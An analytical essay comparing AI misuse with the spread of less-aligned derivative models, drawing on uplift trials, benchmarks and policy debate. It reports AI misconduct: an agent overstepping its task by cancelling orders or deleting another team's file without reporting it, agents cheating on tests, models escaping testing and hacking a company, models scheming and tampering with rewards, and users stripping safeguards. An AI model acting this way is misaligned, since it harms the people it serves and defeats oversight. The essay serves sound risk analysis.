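# Deliberate misuse and the spread of less-aligned AI models: two threat models and the policies that follow

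## Two threat models and the terms they use

A threat model, a term from computer security, describes who or what causes a harm, how, and what someone would have to stop to prevent it. Two threat models compete for attention in debates over general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. One is deliberate misuse, in which a person or group uses an AI model to cause harm they intend. The other is that less-aligned models become common through diffusion, the spread of AI models, and of modified or imitated versions of them, beyond the original developer's control. A less-aligned model has weaker safeguards, or shows more unintended behaviour, than the model it derives from or competes with. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, whether its developer trained them into it or a provider placed them around it. Unintended behaviour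 is harmful action a model takes that neither its developer nor its user asked for.

Two hypothetical cases show the difference. In the first, a man with some training in biology wants to kill many strangers. His earlier attempts failed because his cultures kept dying and he couldn't tell why. He then puts his questions to a capable AI model, which does exactly what he asks, and with its help he gets past the step where he kept failing.

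A company that orders medicines for a few dozen clinics rents a large AI model from its developer. The office manager finds a free modified version that runs on one cheap machine, tries it for an afternoon and switches over. Weeks later, a backlog of orders sets off an alarm, and the model clears the alarm by cancelling the orders. Several clinics run out of insulin. Neither the company nor whoever made the modified version wanted this to happen. Several thousand other businesses have installed the same version.

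| | Deliberate misuse | Diffusion of less-aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Whose intention matters | The user's, who wants the harm | Nobody's; operators want cheap, useful work |
| What spreads | Dangerous know-how, to the few people who would act on it | The models, flaws included, to many ordinary operators |
| How harm grows | With the number of malicious people and the help each one gets | With the number of copies at work and the tasks each one does |
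| What would stop it | Keeping capable models from malicious people, refusing and monitoring their requests, defending their targets | Fewer bad copies in use, better behaviour from each copy, limits on what a model may do unsupervised |

### Weights, copies and derivatives

Both threat models depend on how people store, share and alter AI models. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run, modify and pass on. A hosted model stays on computers its provider controls. Customers reach it through a website or a programming interface, and the provider can monitor or restrict their use, or withdraw access.

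The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, including an intermediate one where customers can adapt a hosted model without receiving its weights. It also distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source", since most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. The most important point for the diffusion account is that publication is irreversible. A website can delete its copy, which is a real obstacle to casual wrongdoers, but anyone who saved the file still has it. The developer also can't ensure that a later fix reaches the copies already in use, as the provider of a hosted model can.

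People make new models from existing ones in several ways. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of chosen data, such as legal documents or text in a minority language. It can also undo a model's training to refuse. Compression shrinks a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, usually by storing each weight with less precision (quantization). Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities.

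A derivative is a model made from another by further training, merging or compression. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the open-model ecosystem, counts a model as derived if it takes over another's weights and changes them, but not if it only borrows the design or the code. Counts of derivatives therefore understate diffusion, because they can miss distilled models, which get their abilities from a teacher model but may have weights entirely their own. The teacher may even be a hosted model whose weights never left the provider's machines.

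Families of derivative models can be large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, to draw family trees linking each derivative to its parent. One tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. It had eighteen direct offspring, five of them fine-tuned and the rest compressed. Only two of the eighteen had offspring of their own, but the family had reached 147 models over five generations when the data were collected. Descriptions get shorter and rely more on templates further down the trees, and about a third of all models on the site have no description. An office manager choosing a free model would often have little information about it. The trees also omit any derivative whose uploader didn't name its parent.

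### Two senses of "less aligned"

Researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a model acts as somebody intends, but the term is ambiguous about whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues note that it can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) use the developer's intentions. They point out that this mostly overlaps with serving the user, because companies generally want their models to be helpful. The two differ when a user makes a request that the developer wants the model to refuse.

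Their example is an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible to users, and only afterwards trained it to be harmless. A tester who tried the version in between reported that "It did its absolute best to satisfy the user's request", however vile the request. When the tester posed as a radical opponent of AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and gave names. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version, but it shows that a model can be more dangerous because it is more obedient to its user.

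So a model that someone has stripped of its safeguards is less aligned with its developer, and may be more aligned with its user. Its spread contributes to deliberate misuse. The model that cancelled the insulin orders is less aligned in a different sense, since it served neither its developer nor its user, and it can do damage even when no one is malicious. A single derivative model may have both faults, and how often they occur together has to be measured.

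The distinction between the senses matters because the usual remedy for one can make the other worse. Guest and colleagues describe the "bad principal problem", where the principal is whoever the model is aligned with. If that person wants to do harm, better alignment makes the model more useful to him and less likely to backfire on him. Research that makes models follow instructions more faithfully would have saved the insulin orders, but it would also have helped the man with the dying cultures, unless something else had kept him from getting the model's help.

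### The arithmetic of each account

Each threat model amounts to a short multiplication. All the numbers that follow are invented, and serve only to show which quantities matter.

For deliberate misuse:

extra successes = users × share who intend mass harm × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

Suppose 10 million people use a model over a year and one in a million of them, or ten people, intends mass harm. If each of the ten makes one attempt, and the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in the year rises from just under 10% to about 26%.

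The bracketed term in the formula is uplift, or how much more someone can do with a model than with other available means. Researchers estimate it by giving the same task to people with the model and people with only, for example, the internet, then comparing the results. Estimating the number of attacks from such a result is much harder because nobody observes the other two factors directly. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* attempts such an estimate for biological weapons, using a simple model that draws on historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events.

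For diffusion:

events per day = deployments × tasks per deployment per day × serious unintended actions per task

A deployment here is one installation of a model in use. Suppose a less-aligned derivative has 100,000 deployments, each doing 1,000 tasks a day, and takes one serious unintended action in every 10 million tasks. Across all deployments, that is 100 million tasks and, on average, ten such actions a day. A tester who watched it do 10,000 tasks would almost certainly see none of them.

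The misuse figure of 0.2 and the diffusion figure of ten can't be compared directly, because the first counts only what the model adds and the second counts everything. To make them comparable, suppose that the original model would have caused one event a day in the same jobs. The derivative then adds nine a day, or 3,285 a year. For the yearly totals to match, an act of mass harm would have to be about 16,000 times as bad as one of these events. Whether it is depends on what "serious" covers. A pandemic is easily that much worse than a spoiled delivery, but it may not be that much worse than a day without power in a large city.

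Averages also don't show whether the events are spread out or clustered. Copies of one model share its flaws, so an unusual input that reaches many of them at once, such as a faulty software update, could produce a month's worth of events in an hour. This clustering makes the worst day much worse without changing the average.

Policies differ in which factor they try to lower. Access controls are rules and checks on who may use a hosted model, obtain its weights or download a derivative. In the misuse formula, they are meant to reduce the number of malicious users. Criminal penalties are meant to reduce the same number by deterring attempts. Refusals and monitoring are meant to lower the success rate with the model. Checks by companies that make DNA to order lower the success rate whether or not the attacker has a model. Stockpiled vaccines reduce how much harm a successful attack does, a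 quantity the formula leaves out.

In the diffusion sum, testing and better training lower the rate of unintended actions per task. Requiring a person to approve risky steps, such as the mass cancellation of orders, catches some of those actions before they do damage. Compute controls are rules on who may obtain or use large amounts of AI computing power, including export controls on chips. They affect how many deployments there can be and who can train a capable model. Withholding weights affects both sums because it lets the provider monitor malicious users and keeps derivatives from multiplying. Prison sentences for would-be poisoners do not reduce the ten daily events in the diffusion sum.

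### Accidents, misuse and structure

These two threat models are related to an older distinction. By the late 2010s, writers on AI policy commonly divided risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where systems behave in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories draw attention only to the last step before the harm. For misuse, this is a malicious individual's motives or access, and for accidents, an engineer's competence or caution. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective for situations in which changing any one person's behaviour would barely change the risk.

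They illustrated it with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to stop, though early commentary had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was considering cutting the unit. More skilled engineers might have helped a little, but they would have faced the same incentives.

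Deliberate misuse fits almost entirely within the old misuse category. Diffusion falls partly under accidents and partly under structural risk. Each cancelled order is an accident, but the presence of the same flawed model in thousands of offices is structural, because a more careful manager at one company would have changed nothing at the others. For the same reason, even sound advice to individual operators does little to reduce the risk from diffusion as a whole.

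Later schemes draw finer distinctions. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's division of risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They separate misalignment from mistakes by whether the AI system knew it was causing harm its developer did not want. "Unintended behaviour" covers both, which is convenient because what the model knew makes no difference to the clinics. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, and the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment altogether.

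The distinction between malicious and reckless actors applies across these schemes. A malicious actor wants the harm, while a reckless one wants something else, usually money or speed, and accepts a risk that falls mostly on other people. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) builds a decision tree from questions about the people who create an AI technology, and the same questions can easily be asked about those who run it. If the office manager expected no serious trouble, the insulin case is "worse than expected" in the paper's terms. If she knew that the modified model was untested and used it anyway because it was cheap, the case is "willful indifference". It would be "criminal weaponization" only if she intended to hurt someone.

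Both versions of the office manager belong to the diffusion account, but it seems wrong to call both of them accidents. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, complains that "accident" suggests something nobody could have foreseen, and replies to one defender of the word that "A known side-effect is not an accident." Other researchers in the same discussion answered that people are often blamed for accidents; the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. The dispute is partly about a word, but the distinction has practical consequences. The threat of a lawsuit or a fine can deter a reckless company, which has money and a reputation to lose, but is much less likely to deter a man who expects to die in his own attack.

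## The case that deliberate misuse is the main danger

People who hold this view think of an AI model as a tool. Tools can break, and careless people can do damage with them, but mass killing usually takes someone who intends it. A faulty model does damage wherever it is running, for example by cancelling orders, and somebody eventually notices. An attacker picks the target where the damage will be greatest, hides what he is doing and tries again if the first attempt fails.

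On this account, the world's main protection so far has been that few people have both the wish to commit mass murder and the skill to do it. Suppose, for illustration, that among 100 million adults, one in a million wants to kill as many strangers as possible, and one in 10,000 has the training to do it with a pathogen. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI models raise the share with the ability to one in a hundred, the expected number rises to one, even though no more people want to kill. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes the same mechanism, with AI "empowering less-skilled individuals by filling knowledge gaps".

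History gives the argument some support. *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, describes how much the American government feared such weapons after the September 2001 attacks. In the years that followed, terrorists only experimented with crude versions that killed few people. They may have lacked the skill for anything better, or they may have had little interest because guns and ordinary bombs work well enough.

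Adam Hadley, who founded Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, makes an argument about priorities in another article for the Combating Terrorism Center. He considers it very unlikely that an AI system will escape human control and cause a catastrophe, and objects that this possibility takes up money and attention while people are already using AI for fraud, radicalisation and child sexual exploitation. This is a fair complaint about speculative risks, but it applies less to the diffusion account, which also concerns ordinary models doing routine work.

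### From motive to harm

An AI-assisted attack has to get through several stages, and different safeguards act at each.

| Stage | What has to happen | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Someone decides to cause mass harm | Work against radicalisation, fear of prison |
| Access | That person gets hold of a capable model | Identity checks, restricted access to dangerous abilities, withheld weights |
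| Uplift | The model gives help that would be hard to get elsewhere | Refusals, monitoring, account bans |
| Execution | The attacker gets materials, does the practical work and avoids arrest | Checks on orders for DNA and chemicals, police work |
| Harm | The attack reaches its victims | Vaccines, software patches, emergency services |

An attacker has to pass every stage, so several imperfect barriers can add up to a good defence, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. Refusals and account bans often do fail together, because someone who runs a downloaded model with its safeguards removed avoids both.

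The chain also differs between attackers. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. The analysts say that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state programme, which other countries have to deter. A state can also hire biologists, so the claim that AI removes a skill barrier applies mainly to individuals and small groups.

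### How readily models help

A model may know how to help a would-be attacker but refuse to do so. Tech Against Terrorism tested what models would disclose in a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which Hadley reported in July 2026. The testers listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, tried 26 of them on 27 models (23 of them open-weight), and graded nearly 2,500 responses. About a third of the responses gave real help with building weapons or preparing attacks meant to kill many people, beyond what a normal web search would have provided.

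The testers also varied the user's stated purpose while keeping the technical content of the request the same. The models complied 17% of the time when the purpose was openly harmful and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be a researcher. This is awkward for developers because some users who say they are researchers are telling the truth, and a model can't identify them from a line of text.

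The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. They refused most often on obvious subjects, turning down about 80% of requests about explosives but complying with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Hadley attributes this gap to developers building safeguards around the questions they expected.

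Testers asked each question once and didn't press on after a refusal, so Hadley calls every figure a lower bound. That is reasonable for the models' willingness to help, but not necessarily for the danger, because the graders judged text rather than anyone's attempt to act on it, and they worked for the body that built the test. Third parties had removed the safeguards from two of the 27 models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model was asked the same number of questions, including those two raised the overall compliance rate by roughly four or five percentage points.

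Other tests have produced quite different numbers. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports on a late 2025 test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as users planning violence. Ten hosted chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time. In spring 2026, GAO investigators got past the safeguards of four widely used hosted platforms and obtained attack plans they judged viable. The percentages depend heavily on the questions and the graders, but no tester has found that mainstream models reliably refuse.

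### Is the information available anyway?

The usual objection is that a determined person could find all this with a search engine. Uplift excludes such help by definition, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets the baseline at search engines, published literature, online forums and other public tools. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

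Hadley's team tried to measure against a baseline of this kind. For each request, they ran equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person would have found in a similar time, and graded how the model's answer differed. On CBRN weapons and explosives, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material, and nine gave accurate operational detail. A single answer beyond the public material is a low threshold, since the models gave about ninety answers each on average. A better answer also may not make anyone more able to carry out an attack.

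Controlled trials come closer to measuring that. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest one in a physical laboratory, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with minimal lab experience, who worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks. The tasks resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Half the participants had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters.

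Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that about 40% of people with models and 19% of those without would succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it can't show that the models made no difference. Pooling the results from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are consistent with a modest benefit or none at all, but not with a fivefold benefit.

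The clearest gain was in growing cells, the step where the would-be killer with the dying cultures was stuck. Among people with models, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The people with models also succeeded about six days sooner, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

That last detail suggests one reason for the weak result. Much laboratory skill is tacit, learned by practice and hard to get from text. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, likewise treats skill as a bigger obstacle than knowledge for untrained people. But the models also often gave incorrect advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found when they reviewed the Massachusetts participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift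 novices in the lab?* Models from 2026 gave better advice. Better models can't supply manual skill, however, so how long the 2025 result will hold depends on whether lack of skill or bad advice was the bigger problem.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that nobody should rely on a lack of hands-on skill to prevent misuse. They say the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Both of these articles come from SecureBio, a biosecurity group whose staff also worked on the trial with the most alarming result so far.

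*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, in which 57 biology novices worked on problems at a computer, some lasting up to 13 hours. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with models. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, so "four times more accurate" slightly overstates the change. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered, though the experts had at most half an hour per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. About 90% of the participants who used models gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them.

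The results for hacking fall somewhere in between. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 157 participants, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to run. Participants attempted three complete attack exercises, and hardly anyone finished the harder ones with or without AI. On the easiest, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Most of the estimates were statistically insignificant. Novices gained most on the opening questions, and the researchers interpret this as AI helping them get started, through some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue.

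So the trials support the skill-barrier argument for desk work but leave it unproved for lab work. They may also have studied the wrong people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that someone with basic university training in biology may benefit more than a novice, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can increasingly run some specialist design software for users. This opens the software to more people and lets experts test many more designs.

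Even a large effect in a trial would not raise the number of attacks in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the Massachusetts trial found a fivefold uplift. They judged a human-caused outbreak twice as likely in that case. The same forecasters had overestimated how much models would help in the original trial, so this estimate also deserves some caution.

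The "available anyway" objection has also taken a new form. In a small trial, the developer Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, rather than with the internet alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the results were not statistically significant. Comparing against an existing model makes sense for a company deciding whether one more release would add to the risk. But if every developer compares against the last model released, each release can look harmless while the total help available keeps growing.

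### Would terrorists bother?

A second objection is that terrorists have historically chosen technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center in May 2026, make this argument and add that many of the feared uses of AI are worst cases that nobody has demonstrated. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and puts propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

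Hadley agrees with most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. A capable open-weight model without safeguards, running on private hardware, is cheap and easy to use. It requires no account, and no company can log its use or cut off the user. An attacker who prefers dependable, inconspicuous tools ought to like it. However, the largest open-weight models are far too big for a home computer, as Hadley partly concedes. For now, someone acting alone who wants complete privacy will usually have to accept a weaker model or trust somebody else to host a strong one.

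Hadley also replies that most help comes in small pieces, rather than as the single decisive secret the sceptics imagine. Over a long exchange, a model might correct a misunderstanding, settle a doubt about the target and discuss the plan seriously when nobody else would. The arithmetic can favour this view, because gains at separate steps multiply. Suppose an attack has three difficult steps and the attacker has a one-in-ten chance at each, so that he succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Tripling his chance at one step raises that to three in a thousand, and tripling it at all three raises it to 27. The wet-lab trial offers a little evidence of gains across many steps, because participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, even though no more of them reached the end.

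Attackers' preference for simple weapons is also less reassuring if AI help is cumulative, since a model can improve a conventional attack too. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that former Boko Haram members said they had begun using AI years earlier. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional threats about as much importance as CBRN ones. Giving conventional attacks that much weight would make the misuse case easier to prove, but it would also weaken the claim that misuse is the main danger, because that claim rests largely on rare attacks with enormous death tolls.

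### The first major attack

No one can yet study a completed AI-enabled attack on that scale, so Stephen Casper and colleagues tried a pre-mortem, in which people assume that something has gone wrong and ask how it happened. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, looks for the causes in specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments over the life of a model. The attacker supplies the intent, but other people's ordinary decisions determine what he can get hold of, which broadly fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective.

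The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. Because the predictions specify a route, they can turn out to be wrong, whereas almost any attack would seem to confirm a general warning that terrorists will use AI. But the decisive test comes only after an attack has happened, and one attack is a small sample. Until then, the predictions are informed judgements about the route and don't show how likely such an attack is.

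### Policies against misuse

If intent and access are the problem, the obvious remedy is to keep dangerous help away from people who would use it to hurt others. Refusals are the simplest way to do that. They had some effect in the RAND trial, where half the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups to get an answer. But a patient attacker can tolerate that delay. Zhang and colleagues report that plausible but wrong answers often work better, because a refusal prompts the user to look elsewhere instead of wasting time on a false answer. However, a model that deceives suspected attackers will sometimes deceive a legitimate virologist, which would give doctors and scientists good reason to stop trusting it.

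Monitoring can detect what refusals miss, such as a worrying pattern across many innocent-looking questions. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists had used its Claude model for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the scientists, though Gounder points out that no law required it to. We can learn little about trained users like these from trials with novices, and their research may have had legitimate purposes.

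The jump from 17% to 42% in the benchmark shows how much currently depends on an unverified claim. A provider that checked its customers' identities could give a vaccine laboratory full access to a model's biology skills and an anonymous account much less. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a similar balance for hacking, in which companies keep developing advanced cyber abilities while preventing their models from enabling new attackers.

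Prosecution is meant to deter attackers, and it increasingly puts pressure on AI companies too. In April 2026, Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over accusations that ChatGPT had advised the alleged gunman in a university shooting (Bond, 2026, *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT*). The threat of charges gives a provider a strong reason to monitor its users, even if it does little to deter attackers.

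Apart from prosecuting attackers, nearly all of these measures need a company between the user and the model. Hadley therefore wants to extend the duties to the sites that distribute open-weight models and the firms that rent out computers to run them. He would have the rental firms investigate customers who make large-scale use of models whose safeguards have been removed, and would expect developers to try removing their own safeguards before publishing any weights.

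## The case that the spread of less-aligned models is the main danger

People who hold this view expect most of the harm from AI models to come from users whom no provider would have reason to ban. These users run clinics, shops and public offices, and they choose a model much as they choose other software, by price, privacy and how well it does in a brief trial. Some of the models they choose will have had little testing, or will have lost their safeguards through repeated modification. A careful developer can't prevent the resulting failures by improving its own model, because the people at risk depend on models made or modified by others.

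### The careless operator

Carelessness can look reasonable to an operator, the person or firm that puts a model to work. The hypothetical derivative model in the diffusion calculation has 100,000 deployments and takes ten serious unintended actions a day. If these are spread evenly, each deployment has about a 3.6% chance of causing at least one in a year. More than 96% of managers will see none that year, and will truthfully tell their colleagues that the model works.

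The harm also falls largely on other people. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to gain by deploying it but not safe enough for society to gain. The same reasoning applies to an operator. Suppose switching to the free model saves a firm $30,000 a year, and a serious failure costs the firm $100,000 and its customers $1 million. If the yearly chance of failure is 3.6%, the firm expects to lose about $3,600 and its customers about $36,000. The firm gains by switching, but the combined expected loss is larger than the saving. If the model failed ten times as often, the firm's own expected loss would exceed the saving and it would keep its old model. Making a bad model somewhat safer can therefore increase the total harm, because firms then have a reason to install it.

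Firms have only recently had this choice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the open-weight model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025. That is surely an exaggeration. They contrast R1 with newer open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, writes that lower costs, privacy and control attract firms to such models, and that many of those firms do not address the risks.

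Independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist", according to Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), so a firm that wanted to address the risks of these models would have little research to consult. The study found that Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.8 resisted attacks better than all three models in the title. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the study itself.

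### The least careful model in wide use

The world's exposure to unintended behaviour depends on how often each model in use fails and how much work it does. When failure rates differ greatly, the worst widely used model accounts for most of the total. Suppose AI models do 100 million tasks a day. A well-aligned model does 90% of them and fails seriously once in 100 million tasks, while a less-aligned one does the other 10% and fails seriously once in a million. On average, the less-aligned model causes 10 serious failures a day and the well-aligned one causes 0.9.

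| | Failures a day, careful model | Failures a day, careless model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 |
| The careful model becomes ten times safer | 0.09 | 10 | 10.09 |
| Half the careless model's work moves to the careful one | 0.95 | 5 | 5.95 |

The careful developer's research, however brilliant, removes about 7% of the failures. Persuading half the careless model's users to switch removes about 45%.

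Real models differ a great deal in at least one kind of bad behaviour. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test covers 25 scenarios and that researchers ran each variant five times. In one run, an agent told to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The researchers built the scenarios to measure cheating, so these rates don't apply to normal use, but the gap would matter to a customer choosing between the two models.

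The results only partly support equating this danger with open-weight models. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two hosted models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). So the least careful model in wide use may well be a hosted one, which its provider can at least repair or withdraw.

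### An essay on operators who take no precautions

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, an essay from early 2025, extends the argument from routine failures to the most severe kind. Loss of control means that people can no longer constrain an AI system even when it is causing harm. The essay's premise is that nearly all research on preventing this assumes an operator who wants to keep control and will take at least basic precautions. The author thinks AI companies and governments probably fit that description even in an arms race, because they have the money and the motive, but someone building on a downloaded model may have neither.

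During a visit to a research centre in August 2024, the author asked several researchers why the spread of less-aligned models didn't worry them more. They most often answered that the strongest models would be inside the laboratories, well ahead of open-weight models, so loss of control would show up there first. The world would then have time to stop the release of open-weight models before they became equally dangerous. The author calls this the view that loss of control is "mainly a labs problem" and finds four faults with it.

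Laboratories might keep quiet about what they see. Anthropic had probably made the strongest disclosure promises, but they covered only deployed models, not those still in development. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, report that models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked companies in July 2026. That fits the researchers' prediction that trouble would appear first in laboratories. OpenAI disclosed its part within days, but the victim, the model-sharing company Hugging Face, had already detected and announced the attack. The disclosure is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI would have reported an escape that no outsider had noticed.

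Even an honest laboratory would have to decide what counts as a warning, and there was no agreed standard. By early 2025, researchers had published experiments in which models schemed against their instructions or tampered with their own rewards. Other researchers disagreed about how much these results mattered, and senior policymakers showed almost no concern.

The author also doubts that one laboratory's alarm would stop the others. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, had argued that open models should be safer against unintended harm because so many people can inspect them. The author replies that if even one laboratory keeps publishing powerful models, the others' restraint does little to reduce the total risk. That is right if people who would have used a withheld model switch to a published one, but it is less convincing if the published model is much weaker or much harder to run, since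 some of them would then use neither.

Governments had not promised to step in either. The industry fiercely opposed California's bill SB 1047, which contained rules for open models that the author considers modest. The situation looked similar in 2026. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an open letter supporting open-weight AI. Its more than a hundred signatories included OpenAI, whose models had carried out the July attack, and Hugging Face, the target of that attack.

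Even a government that wanted to restrict open models would run into practical obstacles:

- The rules would have to apply nearly everywhere. Otherwise companies could run the models through subsidiaries in countries without such rules, and a single loss of control anywhere could be catastrophic for everyone.
- Governments would have to agree on them quickly. The author cites an estimate that open models were about a year behind, with a range of 5 to 22 months.
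- Weights can leak. In 2023, Meta shared a language model with selected researchers, and within a week someone had made the weights available to anyone.
- Enforcement would mean searching for files on private computers. Decades of laws against pirated films and software have not kept people from getting them, so a serious ban might need extreme penalties and surveillance.

The author opposes such surveillance, considers open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods, and wants research into alternatives while there is still time.

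Some of the essay's evidence does not concern careless operators. In one test, R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. In 2023, the anonymous developer of ChaosGPT told an AI agent to destroy humanity. ChaosGPT did no serious damage, but it supports the author's claim that someone will attempt anything an agent can do. However, it belongs in the misuse account because its developer intended harm.

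### How much warning the laboratories can give

In the first reply to the essay, a commenter who works on techniques for controlling AI systems corrects its premise. The commenter says these techniques are by definition for developers who want to reduce the risk, so studying them doesn't imply a belief that every developer will be careful. This is a fair point about what researchers believe, but it still leaves no technique for cases where the operator is careless.

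Whether the laboratories' lead provides enough warning is more important. By 2026 the lead was shorter than the Astral Codex Ten essay's estimate. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months for hacking skills. The essay is still fairly relaxed about a takeover by open-weight models. It argues that if hosted models are aligned by then, they will have about six months to warn people, prepare for the danger and plan, and defenders will keep an advantage afterwards. That condition matters because its author also says that nobody yet knows how to align AI.

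Six months is enough to repair a known software flaw or change the settings on a hosted service, but it is very short for passing an ordinary law, let alone agreeing a treaty. The time available may also be less than the lead, because a published model can gain abilities after its release. Another commenter cites Meta's Llama 3 405B, published in July 2024. By February 2025, developers could cheaply fine-tune it on only a thousand worked examples to reason at length before answering, which had not been possible at its release. If laboratories discover a dangerous ability and a cheap way to bring it out, the same method may work on models that people downloaded long before, and a safety test on the day of release cannot rule this out.

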